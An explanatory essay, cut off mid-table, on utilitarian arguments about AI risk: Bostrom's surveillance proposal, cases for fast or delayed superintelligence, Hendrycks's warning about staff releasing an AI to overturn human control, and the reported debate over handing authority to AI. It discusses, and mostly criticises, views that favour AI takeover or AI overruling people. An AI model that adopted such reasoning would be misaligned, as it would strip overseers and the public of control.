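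Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely" unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in world economic output of more than half, lasting over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 flu together killed less than half that share of humanity.

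The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way of making states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have very varied motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

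Bostrom calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Why he pairs policing with world governance

Not every black ball requires a villain. Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | Example | Cause of the devastation | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make at home | A few people want destruction and have the means | Preventive policing |
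| 2a | Nuclear arsenals that invite a first strike | Powerful states have strong reasons to attack | Global governance |
| 2b | Much more severe global warming | Vast numbers of people each gain by doing slight damage | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Well-meaning people miscalculate | Greater caution, if nobody less careful follows |

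Bostrom discusses AI only briefly in the paper. In a note on type 2a, he describes a race to build superintelligence in which the leading developer must either launch a system before it is safe or lose the lead to someone more reckless. Such a race is a reason for agreements among governments and companies, but it is a reason to watch ordinary citizens only if small groups could build or misuse a dangerous system themselves.

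Bostrom turns to policing and governance after considering other remedies. He argues that halting all technology would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate forever. Controlling materials works for uranium but would not stop a weapon made from something as common as glass. He estimates that making people kinder, even enough to halve the apocalyptic residual, would cut the type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would need. Suppose there are 8,000 potential attackers and the number needed could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Removing 4,000 potential attackers prevents disaster only if the weapon needs between 4,001 and 8,000, which has a probability of about 7.5 per cent.

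The figure of 8,000 follows from his suggestion that more than one person in a million may belong to the residual. If 8,000 people each try once and the police stop 99.9 per cent of them, eight succeed. The world could survive losing eight cities, but perhaps not eight releases of a virus that kills billions. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping everyone, the police could miss only about one attempt in 800,000.

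Even if most countries policed this well, one state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, could let through an attack that killed people everywhere. States can also use dangerous technologies themselves. Bostrom therefore wants a world authority able to compel governments, and he believes that such an authority and such policing would together guard against most vulnerabilities. He writes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, the authority could be a single superpower dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency, and need not be a democratic federation.

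### The "High-tech Panopticon"

To show what intensive policing could look like, Bostrom describes a world where everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck. The tag's cameras and microphones send encrypted recordings to computers, where AI looks for suspicious behaviour. If the AI flags something, an officer at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate parts of the body, and other people and programs watch the officers. Bostrom says he chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of how such a system might be used.

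He calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world output. For eight billion people, that is $1.1 trillion a year. The $140 is hypothetical, not an estimate of what the system would cost to build and run. He adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

A surveillance network would take years to build, but governments might have only hours or days to react if a blogger explained how to turn a new laboratory result into a weapon. Bostrom therefore considers building the network in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and acknowledges that someone might put the network into full use.

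### The dispute over what he meant

In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp write that Bostrom "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems", which an authoritarian state might take over. Both worked in the field, Cremer at Bostrom's own institute in Oxford and Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge.

Bostrom's defenders call this a misreading. They say that his argument requires surveillance only if a particular kind of black ball exists, and that he discusses the danger of tyranny. Cremer and Kemp had anticipated this reply in a footnote, noting that he published in a policy journal and then promoted the idea in a magazine article, a podcast and a TED talk with over 2.5 million views, all of which stressed surveillance. Cremer thinks it matters who reads the idea and how they interpret it, not whether Bostrom was speculating.

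The defenders are right on the main point. Bostrom claims that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the hypothesis's probability. He says explicitly that he has not settled whether they would be desirable all things considered. He recommends starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories.

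He opens the paper with a list of policy implications, and says that his argument should make people more favourable to such powers. He ends by advising anyone able to influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes in those areas may be the only general protection. He warns readers that he will say "almost nothing about the potential downsides", and although he later spends several paragraphs on them, he does not weigh them against his longer case for surveillance.

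Cremer and Kemp use the surveillance proposal as one example in a broader criticism of existential-risk research. They say that a "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, dominates the field although few people share its values. In a survey they cite, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They want researchers to study the causes of catastrophes separately from the ethics of the far future, and they want the public to help decide which risks are worth taking. Public deliberation would not necessarily rule out surveillance, since frightened voters might choose it.

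Writing from inside the field in 2021, they complain that the movement is too reluctant to restrict AI, which is nearly the opposite of the libertarian complaint. They criticise Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* for recommending research on making advanced AI safe instead of delaying, stopping or democratically controlling its development.

Cremer (2021), in a forum post also titled *Democratising Risk*, reported that senior scholars had tried to prevent the paper's publication for fear of offending funders. She did not know whether the fear was justified. Several grantmakers, including one at Open Philanthropy, replied that they would not penalise such criticism, and some offered to fund more of it. Another commenter found the paper poorly argued because it attempted too much. A book version by Cremer and Kemp (2024) added that the approach serves elites who themselves contribute to existential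 risk.

### Objections and replies

**Few people want mass destruction.** Bostrom agrees, but a tiny fraction of eight billion can still be thousands of people. He points to Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons. These cases show that some organised groups have the motive, but they aren't evidence for his figure of one person in a million, which he offers only as plausible. The exact number matters a great deal if each attacker can destroy one city, and much less if a single attacker can kill billions. The objection also doesn't apply to type 2 vulnerabilities, because ordinary ambition and fear are enough to start an arms race.

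Defensive technology may keep pace with dangerous technology. Vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems might defeat an engineered virus without surveillance. Some critics go further and argue that faster progress is safer because it brings antidotes sooner. For example, suppose an urn holds ten balls, one representing a deadly technology and another its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the deadly one comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw five at a time, the two often come out together, and the deadly one comes out first only 28 per cent of the time.

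This assumes that an antidote works as soon as someone discovers it, but a vaccine has to reach billions of people, while an attacker may need to release a virus only once. Bostrom prefers to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, though he doubts that this would be enough where attack has a lasting advantage over defence. His defenders add that a technology counts as a black ball only if ordinary defences fail. This definition makes the argument harder to refute, but it doesn't show that any such technology exists, and the critics may be right that none does.

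A surveillance state can itself cause catastrophe. A government charged with preventing every disaster would have to stay in power to do so, which would give it reasons to crush dissent, keep the most dangerous weapons for itself and suppress inventions that might strengthen its rivals. A small faction could capture it, and governments have often killed their own citizens in enormous numbers. In a note, Bostrom considers a version of this danger in which rulers with an AI police force and robot workers no longer need most of their people. He adds that such rulers might also have less reason to kill them.

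He answers that the risk may be worth taking. A careful system built in calm times might pre-empt a worse one built in a panic, and its designers could require several independent bodies to approve each use. He admits that whether this would work in practice needs further study. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the world is vulnerable and a 50 per cent chance that surveillance would then save it. Surveillance would cut the risk of disaster by five percentage points, so it is worth having only if it raises the risk of an equally bad tyranny by less than that.

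A longtermist may consider permanent tyranny worse than devastation, because Bostrom's threshold for devastation could leave 85 per cent of humanity alive to rebuild, whereas the tyranny would never end. If tyranny is ten times worse, the acceptable increase in risk falls to half a percentage point. A later section covers estimates of the actual risk of permanent tyranny.

**Open societies correct their errors better.** Bostrom set out much of this argument himself in 2005. When a state adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can emigrate, its rivals can overtake it, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. Under a bad singleton, none of this would be possible. Critics who defend open societies add that governments often make shared problems worse even when they have the power to solve them. Many subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming because the beneficiaries are well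 organised. A world government might do the same on a larger scale.

The reply is that trial and error works only if people survive the errors. Bostrom also observes that the superpowers achieved only limited disarmament during decades under the threat of nuclear war, although the danger was obvious. Yet he credits treaties and other nonproliferation efforts with helping to keep the number of nuclear states down to nine, and he accepts that the Montreal Protocol dealt successfully with ozone depletion. Independent states agreed to those measures without a world government, so they are better evidence for specific treaties than for a general power over every nation.

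### Utilitarian premises and ordinary prudence

The vulnerable world hypothesis is a claim about technology, so its truth does not depend on any moral theory. Bostrom deliberately set his threshold for catastrophe well below extinction. He expected that even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if it were truly necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Someone who cares only about people now alive can agree, so rejecting the total view does not refute the argument.

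Moral premises matter much more when the danger is merely possible. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an invention that would kill 1.2 billion people, and ten years of universal monitoring, at $140 per person a year, would remove that danger. The monitoring would save an expected 12 million lives at about $930,000 each, more than 200 times the cost of saving a life with bed nets. If the invention would instead cause extinction, and 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake, the cost falls to about $11 per life. A utilitarian who holds the total view will then think the monitoring is well worth the money, unless the calculation also includes the risk that monitoring leads to permanent tyranny.

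The older argument about competition relies more heavily on concern for the far future, since most victims of that competition would live long after everyone now alive has died. Bostrom wants to preserve friendship, humour and art as well as pleasure, so the argument does not require utilitarianism.

Ordinary prudence is enough to justify many of the narrower measures he suggests. Governments could require licenses for amateur genetic engineering, monitor disease outbreaks, and have a few closely watched companies supply DNA so that customers don't need their own synthesis machines. Limits on compute would likewise control an input without requiring surveillance of the whole population.

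Universal surveillance is much harder to justify without utilitarian premises. Greaves and MacAskill's argument to non-utilitarians holds only if the sacrifices are small and serious rights are respected. Making everyone wear a camera around their neck would fail both conditions.

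## Utilitarian arguments for building AI quickly

Bostrom's 2003 argument for putting safety before speed assumes that a catastrophe would destroy almost all future value and that people who might never exist matter morally. A utilitarian who rejects either assumption has much less reason to delay AI, and may have reason to build it quickly.

### Asteroids and successors

Matthew Barnett considers himself an effective altruist but disagrees with most of the movement about slowing AI down. He points out that an asteroid big enough to wipe out complex life would leave nobody to build a later civilisation, whereas AI systems that killed or disempowered humanity would still exist and might settle the galaxy. If they were conscious and lived well, a utilitarian would have to count their wellbeing like anyone else's. Barnett compares such a takeover to the ordinary way each generation dies and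 the next carries on.

Barnett infers that the usual case for delaying AI depends on a preference for the human species, and utilitarians from Bentham to Singer have held that species is morally irrelevant. His position comes close to successionism, the acceptance of AI as humanity's replacement, but he says that human extinction would be a disaster for the people alive at the time. He also accepts that someone could build a utilitarian case for delay by showing that AIs would be unconscious or would cause immense suffering, but he complains that effective altruists have rarely tried to do so.

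How far his argument weakens the case for delay depends on how good the AI civilisation would be. Suppose it would be worth a fraction *k* of a human one. If a delay lowers the risk of takeover by Δp, and civilisation would last *T* years, the longest delay worth accepting is Δp × (1 − *k*) × *T*. For a billion-year future and a one-point reduction in risk:

- *k* = 0 (the AI civilisation is worthless): ten million years
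- *k* = 0.5: five million years
- *k* = 0.9: one million years
- *k* = 1: no delay

Barnett's argument therefore holds only if AIs would produce about as much value as humans would, and 90 per cent as much would be far too little. He thinks the uncertainty is symmetrical, since an AI civilisation might be far better or far worse than ours and nobody has much evidence either way.

Waiting can be the better choice even when an AI future is as likely to be better than a human one as it is to be worse. If a human future is worth 100 and an AI future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 200, both have an expected value of 100. People who could find out which it was before deciding would choose the AI future only if it was worth 200, which would raise the expected value to 150. Ten thousand years of research would take up only 0.001 per cent of a billion-year future. Someone who holds the total view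 and has no preference for humans may therefore still want to go slowly, provided that research could answer the question and people would act on the answer.

Barnett's critics deny that the uncertainty is symmetrical. Some doubt that AIs will be conscious, and a 50 per cent chance that they will not be would reduce *k* to 0.5, all else being equal. Barnett replies that many effective altruists are functionalists, who think that consciousness depends on what a system computes rather than what it is made of, so they can hardly assume that AIs will lack it. He also expects commercial pressure to produce AIs with complex preferences. But a chess program can pursue a goal without anyone supposing that it feels anything, and it remains an open question whether pursuing a goal means having morally important preferences.

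Others argue that the AIs' goals would be worthless. Children share genes and a culture with their parents, so each generation passes on much of what it cares about, but an AI need not share those values. Barnett answers that developers will train AIs on human writing, and that "human values" is no better a standard than "North American values". The critics are more convincing than Barnett if the takeover is violent. Killing eight billion people to get its way would be strong evidence that an AI does not care about wellbeing, so there would be little reason to expect it to fill the galaxy with happy minds. A gradual and peaceful loss of human control would be much weaker evidence of such indifference.

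A third group of critics readily accept the charge. They value humanity's survival for its own sake, and see no more need to apologise for this than for valuing sentience. Barnett grants that they are entitled to this preference but says it isn't utilitarian. He also doubts that most people share it strongly. He imagines a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone alive enjoys a century of utopia, then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens arrive. In the second, people endure two hellish years, after which there is a new population of humans. Most people would probably choose the first, which suggests that they would not accept terrible suffering to preserve the species, though they might still give up a good deal for it.

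### Bostrom's surgery

Barnett's positive argument for building AI quickly is that it could save people alive today. In one exchange, he supposed that AI has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, and that a ten-year pause would halve it. The pause would save an expected 80 million people. But if AI could otherwise have prevented the 68 million deaths he expects each year, 680 million people would die because of the pause. His opponent agreed that a pause would do more harm than good if it reduced the risk by less than about one percentage point per year and future lives did not count, but expected a larger reduction. Barnett's calculation also assumes that AI would end death from the day it arrived.

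Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out this trade-off in detail, counting only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease must decide whether and when to have. He thinks this analogy is better than Russian roulette, which he rejects. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die too.

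In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. A successful superintelligence would rejuvenate everyone, so that they faced only the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone immediately, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

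which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success would give people only 60 years, perhaps because ageing proved incurable, the limit falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

The limit also depends on how people value later years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, which Bostrom treats as medium, a year of life about 23 years from now counts half as much as a year now. The table applies his formulas to a choice between launching immediately and never launching.

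| Life expectancy after success | Quality of that life | Highest acceptable risk | With 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | Same as now | 97% | 44% |
| 1,400 years | Twice as good | 99% | 72% |
| 60 years | Same as now | 33% | 15% |
| 60 years | Twice as good | 67% | 58% |

The 97 per cent figure thus applies only if someone values their thousandth year of life as much as their next one. The lower limits are still far above the risks that most people would accept.

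### How long to wait

A patient may do better to wait for a more skilful surgeon, and safety research may make a later launch less dangerous. Bostrom derives the delay *t* that gives existing people the most expected years of life:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p* is the risk of launching today, *r* is the continuous rate at which research shrinks that risk, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression inside the brackets is 1 or less, the best policy is to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

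| Risk if launched today | Risk shrinks by 1% a year | By 10% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and safety research reduces it fairly slowly but still usefully. If research is very fast, a short wait removes most of the danger, and if it is very slow, people die while waiting for little gain in safety. Discounting at 3 per cent usually lengthens the best delay, because the extra centuries of life that a launch might bring count for less. With a 20 per cent initial risk that shrinks by a tenth each year, it extends the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years. But if life after a successful launch would be much better than life now, discounting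 can be a reason to launch sooner.

The short delays result largely from a simplification. In the model, 2.5 per cent of people die every year, starting now, to match an average of 40 remaining years. The real rate is about 0.8 per cent a year, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people alive today will die decades from now. The model therefore overstates the loss of life in the early years of waiting by a factor of about three. With the real death rate, the best undiscounted delay in the 20 per cent case is roughly a decade instead of eight months.

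Bostrom then adds several complications:

- **Caution about one's own life.** Few people would toss a coin to double their remaining lifespan or die at once, although the expected number of years is the same. Allowing for this lengthens the wait somewhat.
- **Inequality.** Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from a failed launch, and many cannot afford to wait. Giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours an earlier launch.
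- **Other medicine.** If people became confident that a treatment would cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI might be sensible, since most of them would live to see it.
- **Uneven progress.** Researchers can learn much more about safety once they have the finished system to examine. He expects a burst of rapid progress at that point, lasting weeks or months, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress, and diminishing returns after that.

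The last of these leads to his advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Developers should move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause, often for months or a few years, before deploying it fully. Tests during the pause should decide when it ends. He would prefer the leading company to use its head start to work on safety, because that kind of pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium might drive research into military programmes or become permanent, and an apparatus strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban might push the future toward totalitarianism.

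Bostrom says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He leaves the impersonal perspective, which includes everyone who might ever live, for future work, and notes that his 2003 paper found very long delays could be best from that perspective. The two papers are compatible because he counts different people in each.

### The case against counting only the living

By the same arithmetic, a person who maximises years of life among the living should switch on a machine that would kill 97 per cent of humanity and extend the lives of the rest to 1,400 years. The 240 million survivors would have 336 billion years of life between them, while eight billion people would have 320 billion without the machine.

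This is a fair reading of the model, since Bostrom says in a note that the risk can stand for the expected share of people who die. A defender could reply that everyone might accept such a lottery in advance if each person had the same 3 per cent chance of surviving. But few people would, and anyone who cares about future generations should find the original gamble worse than the bargain. The bargain leaves 240 million people who could have descendants, while the gamble, with its 97 per cent risk of extinction, would probably leave nobody.

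In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He argues that readers will remember the surgery analogy and the advice to hurry, but if they object, Bostrom can say that he was only exploring one moral perspective. Häggström thinks scholars are responsible for what they choose to publish first, particularly if a catastrophe could happen before they publish the follow-up.

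Bostrom has replied to critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one component of a more plausible ethics, and thinks philosophers should work out the implications of each component separately. His earlier papers did this for the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments make decisions. This is a fair defence of the method, and the paper states in both its abstract and its conclusion that it considers only existing people.

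Häggström also complains that the paper measures people's welfare and neglects most of what they want. Bostrom considers old people's concern for their grandchildren, but concludes that young people's concern for their grandparents roughly cancels it out. His calculation omits people who want humanity to continue after everyone they know has died. One defender of the paper cites falling birth rates, and Bostrom cites governments' habit of running up debts, as signs that people give posterity little weight in practice. But choosing to have fewer children does not show that a couple would accept human extinction.

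Häggström thinks Bostrom's most serious omission is consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should approve before anyone launches a superintelligence. Bostrom's own surgery analogy supports Häggström, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission even when the operation is plainly a good idea. The analogy also raises a problem for both men, because people disagree about whether to launch a superintelligence and nobody can launch one for only those who agree.

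Other critics object that the model includes only death or success, when people might instead survive under human or artificial rulers who made their lives worse than death. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human interests) might not kill everyone, and counts this as a reason to tolerate a higher risk of misalignment. But the possibility of survival is a reason to tolerate less risk if some survivors would wish they had died. The paper also gives no probability that medicine will cure ageing without superintelligence, although such a cure would greatly reduce the loss of life from waiting.

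### The "insider threat"

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, agrees with Barnett about what utilitarianism implies but takes it as a reason to keep utilitarians away from AI. In *Suicidal Compassion*, published in AI Frontiers in September 2026, he argues that if AIs become sentient, they may get more pleasure than humans can from each unit of electricity, and that a utilitarian should then give them everything. Philosophers have long objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster" that turns resources into happiness with extraordinary efficiency, and Hendrycks thinks AI companies might build one.

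He worries about what these employees would do under pressure, though he does not say that they want to kill anyone and allows that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction. In his example, the public votes to limit AI's power and keep humans in charge permanently. Some utilitarians would call this lock-in, because it could prevent an immense amount of happiness among future AIs, and they might release a system able to overturn the decision.

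Suppose an employee believes that permanent human control is worth 100, and that a released AI has a 50 per cent chance of creating a civilisation worth 1,000 and a 50 per cent chance of leaving nothing. Releasing the AI has an expected value of 500, so it is better than permanent human control. But if the civilisation would last a billion years, waiting a thousand years to raise the chance of success to 51 per cent would be better still. The temptation to act rashly is strongest when the opportunity seems about to disappear, as it does with the vote in Hendrycks's example.

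Hendrycks's evidence that people inside the industry think this way is uneven. The most concrete is an academic paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman, "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", which argues that total wellbeing would be much greater in a world populated by such efficient minds. It also describes a compromise in which digital minds receive 99.99 per cent of resources and humans 0.01 per cent. Hendrycks compares the human share to a terrarium. By Bostrom's old estimate of 10¹³ stars in the Virgo Supercluster, 0.01 per cent would be a billion stars. The compromise suggests that utilitarians can be generous to humans while giving up little total wellbeing, though Hendrycks is right that it does not show which they would choose if they could not have both.

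AI Frontiers also reports that Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5 per cent because they think it will be fitter to survive. These figures are his impressions, not survey results. Even the 10 per cent may not be utilitarians, because someone can believe that AIs will be better moral agents without wanting to maximise pleasure.

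Other quotations come from people whom Hendrycks distinguishes from utilitarians. Accelerationists want to increase intelligence, complexity and energy use, and some of them see AI as humanity's rightful heir. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has said that "we should not resist succession", and Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly called digital life "the natural and desirable next step". The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity and regard this as the next stage of evolution (transcript on openparliament.ca). These remarks show that successionism has prominent supporters, but not that utilitarianism led anyone to it.

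Better evidence for the link comes from writers on AI policy. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian philosopher who has worked at Forethought, argues for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. His former colleague Tom Davidson has written that a takeover by a human might be worse than one by AI, but he was comparing AI with a lone dictator, not a democracy. Neither example concerns an employee of an AI company. For evidence about such employees, Hendrycks relies mainly on personal and professional ties, which the next section examines.

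In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion among effective altruists, one participant replied that the movement is almost obsessively worried about human extinction. Utilitarians can prefer human control if they doubt that AIs will be conscious, or fear that AIs will suffer. Another participant pointed out that even a committed successionist needs to solve the alignment problem first, since an AI with arbitrary goals will not maximise anyone's wellbeing. Hendrycks's argument depends on utilitarians trusting an AI's values, so this reply limits the danger to people who think, perhaps mistakenly, that they have already solved the problem.

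### Eigenism

Hendrycks's alternative is a theory in which concern for others depends on how closely they are connected to oneself. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) defines an agent's interest as the sum of *c*(*i*) × *w*(*i*) over every being *i* capable of wellbeing, where *w* is the being's wellbeing and *c* is its connectedness to the agent, from 0 to 1. The theory is meant to fall between egoism, which sets *c* at 1 for oneself and 0 for everyone else, and utilitarianism, which sets it at 1 for everyone.

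He measures connectedness by shared information, such as memories, values and habits, and divides the credit for each piece equally among everyone who has it. For example, your identity might consist of ten equally important pieces: six that only you have, three that you share with your spouse, and one that all eight billion people share. Your connectedness to yourself would then be 0.6 + 0.15, or 0.75. Your connectedness to your spouse would be 0.15, so your spouse's wellbeing would count a fifth as much as yours. A stranger's would count about one 60-billionth as much.

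A community can use the same sum to judge its policies by the pattern of laws, memories and relationships that its members share. One such policy might be to replace a billion flourishing humans with 100 trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. On the total view, enough such lives always outweigh the loss. In Hendrycks's calculation, the AIs carry almost none of the community's pattern, and any generic information they do carry is split 100 trillion ways. Adding more AIs hardly increases the total and may reduce it, because it shifts credit from happy people to barely happy machines.

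Dividing the credit has other implausible consequences, according to *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, an essay on the Bentham's Bulldog blog. If many copies of a person are already being tortured, creating thousands more would add almost nothing to the harm. If everyone is miserable, creating a crowd of slightly less miserable people would count as an improvement. The essay also criticizes Hendrycks's illustrative estimates, which give a person's own interests about 360 billion times the weight of a foreign stranger's. With those weights, a person's enjoyment of a single meal would matter more than feeding everyone in India.

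Hendrycks offers the estimates as rough illustrations and says a better measure of connectedness may exist. A different measure might place the strangers closer, but the torture example follows from dividing credit among copies. That division also blocks replacement by AIs, so he would have to fix the torture example without losing the block on replacement.

A person can oppose replacing humanity without accepting eigenism, for example by believing that people have rights, so nobody may kill or disempower them to make room for happier beings. The problem Hendrycks identified also extends beyond utilitarianism. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) reviews three recent books on the moral standing of animals and AI, and finds that all three endorse general principles that could rank human interests very low but then recommend fairly conservative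 policies.

Hendrycks also proposes that, once AI can do most AI research, the US government should block the influence of utilitarians inside the companies. He argues that it is undemocratic for a worldview most people reject to guide such a technology. His essay doesn't explain how officials would identify these employees, and screening researchers for their moral philosophy would also raise democratic problems.

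### Handing over decisions

Two months later, a news report appeared to support part of his warning. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should, if it could do so safely. The sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Anthropic replied that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control and that it trains its AI model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

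Supporters of handing authority to AI compare it to adopting self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. Likewise, if AI could cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide might lead to deaths and become unethical. Amodei said in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. But Mills also quotes him as saying that in many cases humans should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

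Rival executives objected publicly without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, told Mills that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though only some of them thought it would be good.

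Amodei rejected the report the same day. In a post quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it perform tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks.

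Those remarks are compatible with the denial if "life-critical" decisions are ones like braking a car or choosing a treatment, but harder to reconcile with it if they include decisions about war or the distribution of wealth. Amodei has argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. In a 2024 essay, he also described one possible economy in which AI systems would allocate resources, perhaps by criteria derived from human values.

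The dispute gives Hendrycks only limited support. The reasons Mills reports concern human lives, and anyone who wants fewer people to die in accidents can share them. None involves sacrificing humans for the happiness of AIs. Amodei's reply includes the principle that no gain in efficiency or security justifies giving up self-determination or legitimate government, which a strict utilitarian could accept only as a rule of thumb. The employees' reported view does share with Hendrycks's scenario a willingness to let AI overrule people when doing so would produce better results. A public that voted to keep humans in charge might have done so for reasons other than results.

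## Historical and financial records of the movement's influence

Effective altruists have published an unusual amount about their own decisions, including interview notes, grant figures and admissions of error, so anyone can check to what extent utilitarian reasoning led the movement's largest funder to AI, and how much it then spent. The financial records also show close ties to Anthropic, which critics interpret in opposite ways.

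### GiveWell and the Singularity Institute

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky recalled meeting Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman soon afterward. They pointed him to Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk was the most promising way to do good, and told him that AI was an especially important risk. The subject fascinated him, but he felt unqualified to judge it. He assumed there were strong arguments against the Singularity Institute's ideas because so few experts endorsed them.

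Other future effective altruists came across the subject on the same few websites. The philosopher Alice Crary (2026) notes in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* that Toby Ord was active on one of Yudkowsky's blogs by 2009. In a June 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, Karnofsky wrote that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors, but that he would attend its Singularity Summit and might change his mind (GiveWell, 2010). Nick Beckstead replied first, saying that he had many questions about existential risks and had been meaning to ask Karnofsky about them. Greaves and MacAskill use Beckstead's later work on tiny chances of enormous payoffs. Another reader of the post objected that GiveWell's usual methods could not assess work on friendly AI.

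When Karnofsky (2011) interviewed the institute's staff the following February, Vassar was planning a panel of experts to interpret research on subjects such as diet. Karnofsky later listed a lack of focus among the institute's faults.

In 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the institute, which hoped to design an AI whose goals matched human values. He argued that even if 100 brilliant, well-qualified people had checked the design, switching it on would be more than 90 per cent likely to end in disaster, because nobody could have tested the theory first. He thought it safer to build AI as a tool, like Google Maps, which displays a route and leaves the driver to decide, than as an "agent" that acts on its own answer. He also doubted the institute's competence, and thought withholding money would probably help its mission more than donating.

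These objections concern engineering and management. Karnofsky separately addressed the argument from enormous stakes, because supporters often told him that "even an infinitesimal chance that it is right" would justify a donation. He rejected this reasoning, which philosophers would call fanatical, and observed that the institute's leading figures seemed to reject it too. But he called reducing existential risk "a fairly promising area for philanthropy" and planned to investigate it. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft and agreed with some of the complaints, especially about its past competence. He thought others were mistaken, including the one about tools, but admitted that the institute had not answered them clearly in writing. Muehlhauser now makes grants for the foundation that Karnofsky later helped lead.

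### What changed Karnofsky's mind

That foundation, Open Philanthropy, grew out of an experimental branch of GiveWell. Its main donor is Good Ventures, which belongs to Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Early in 2016 Karnofsky argued that AI risk was an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy, and in September Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, summarised how he had come round. His longer document gives these reasons:

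| Reason | Is it utilitarian? |
|---|---|
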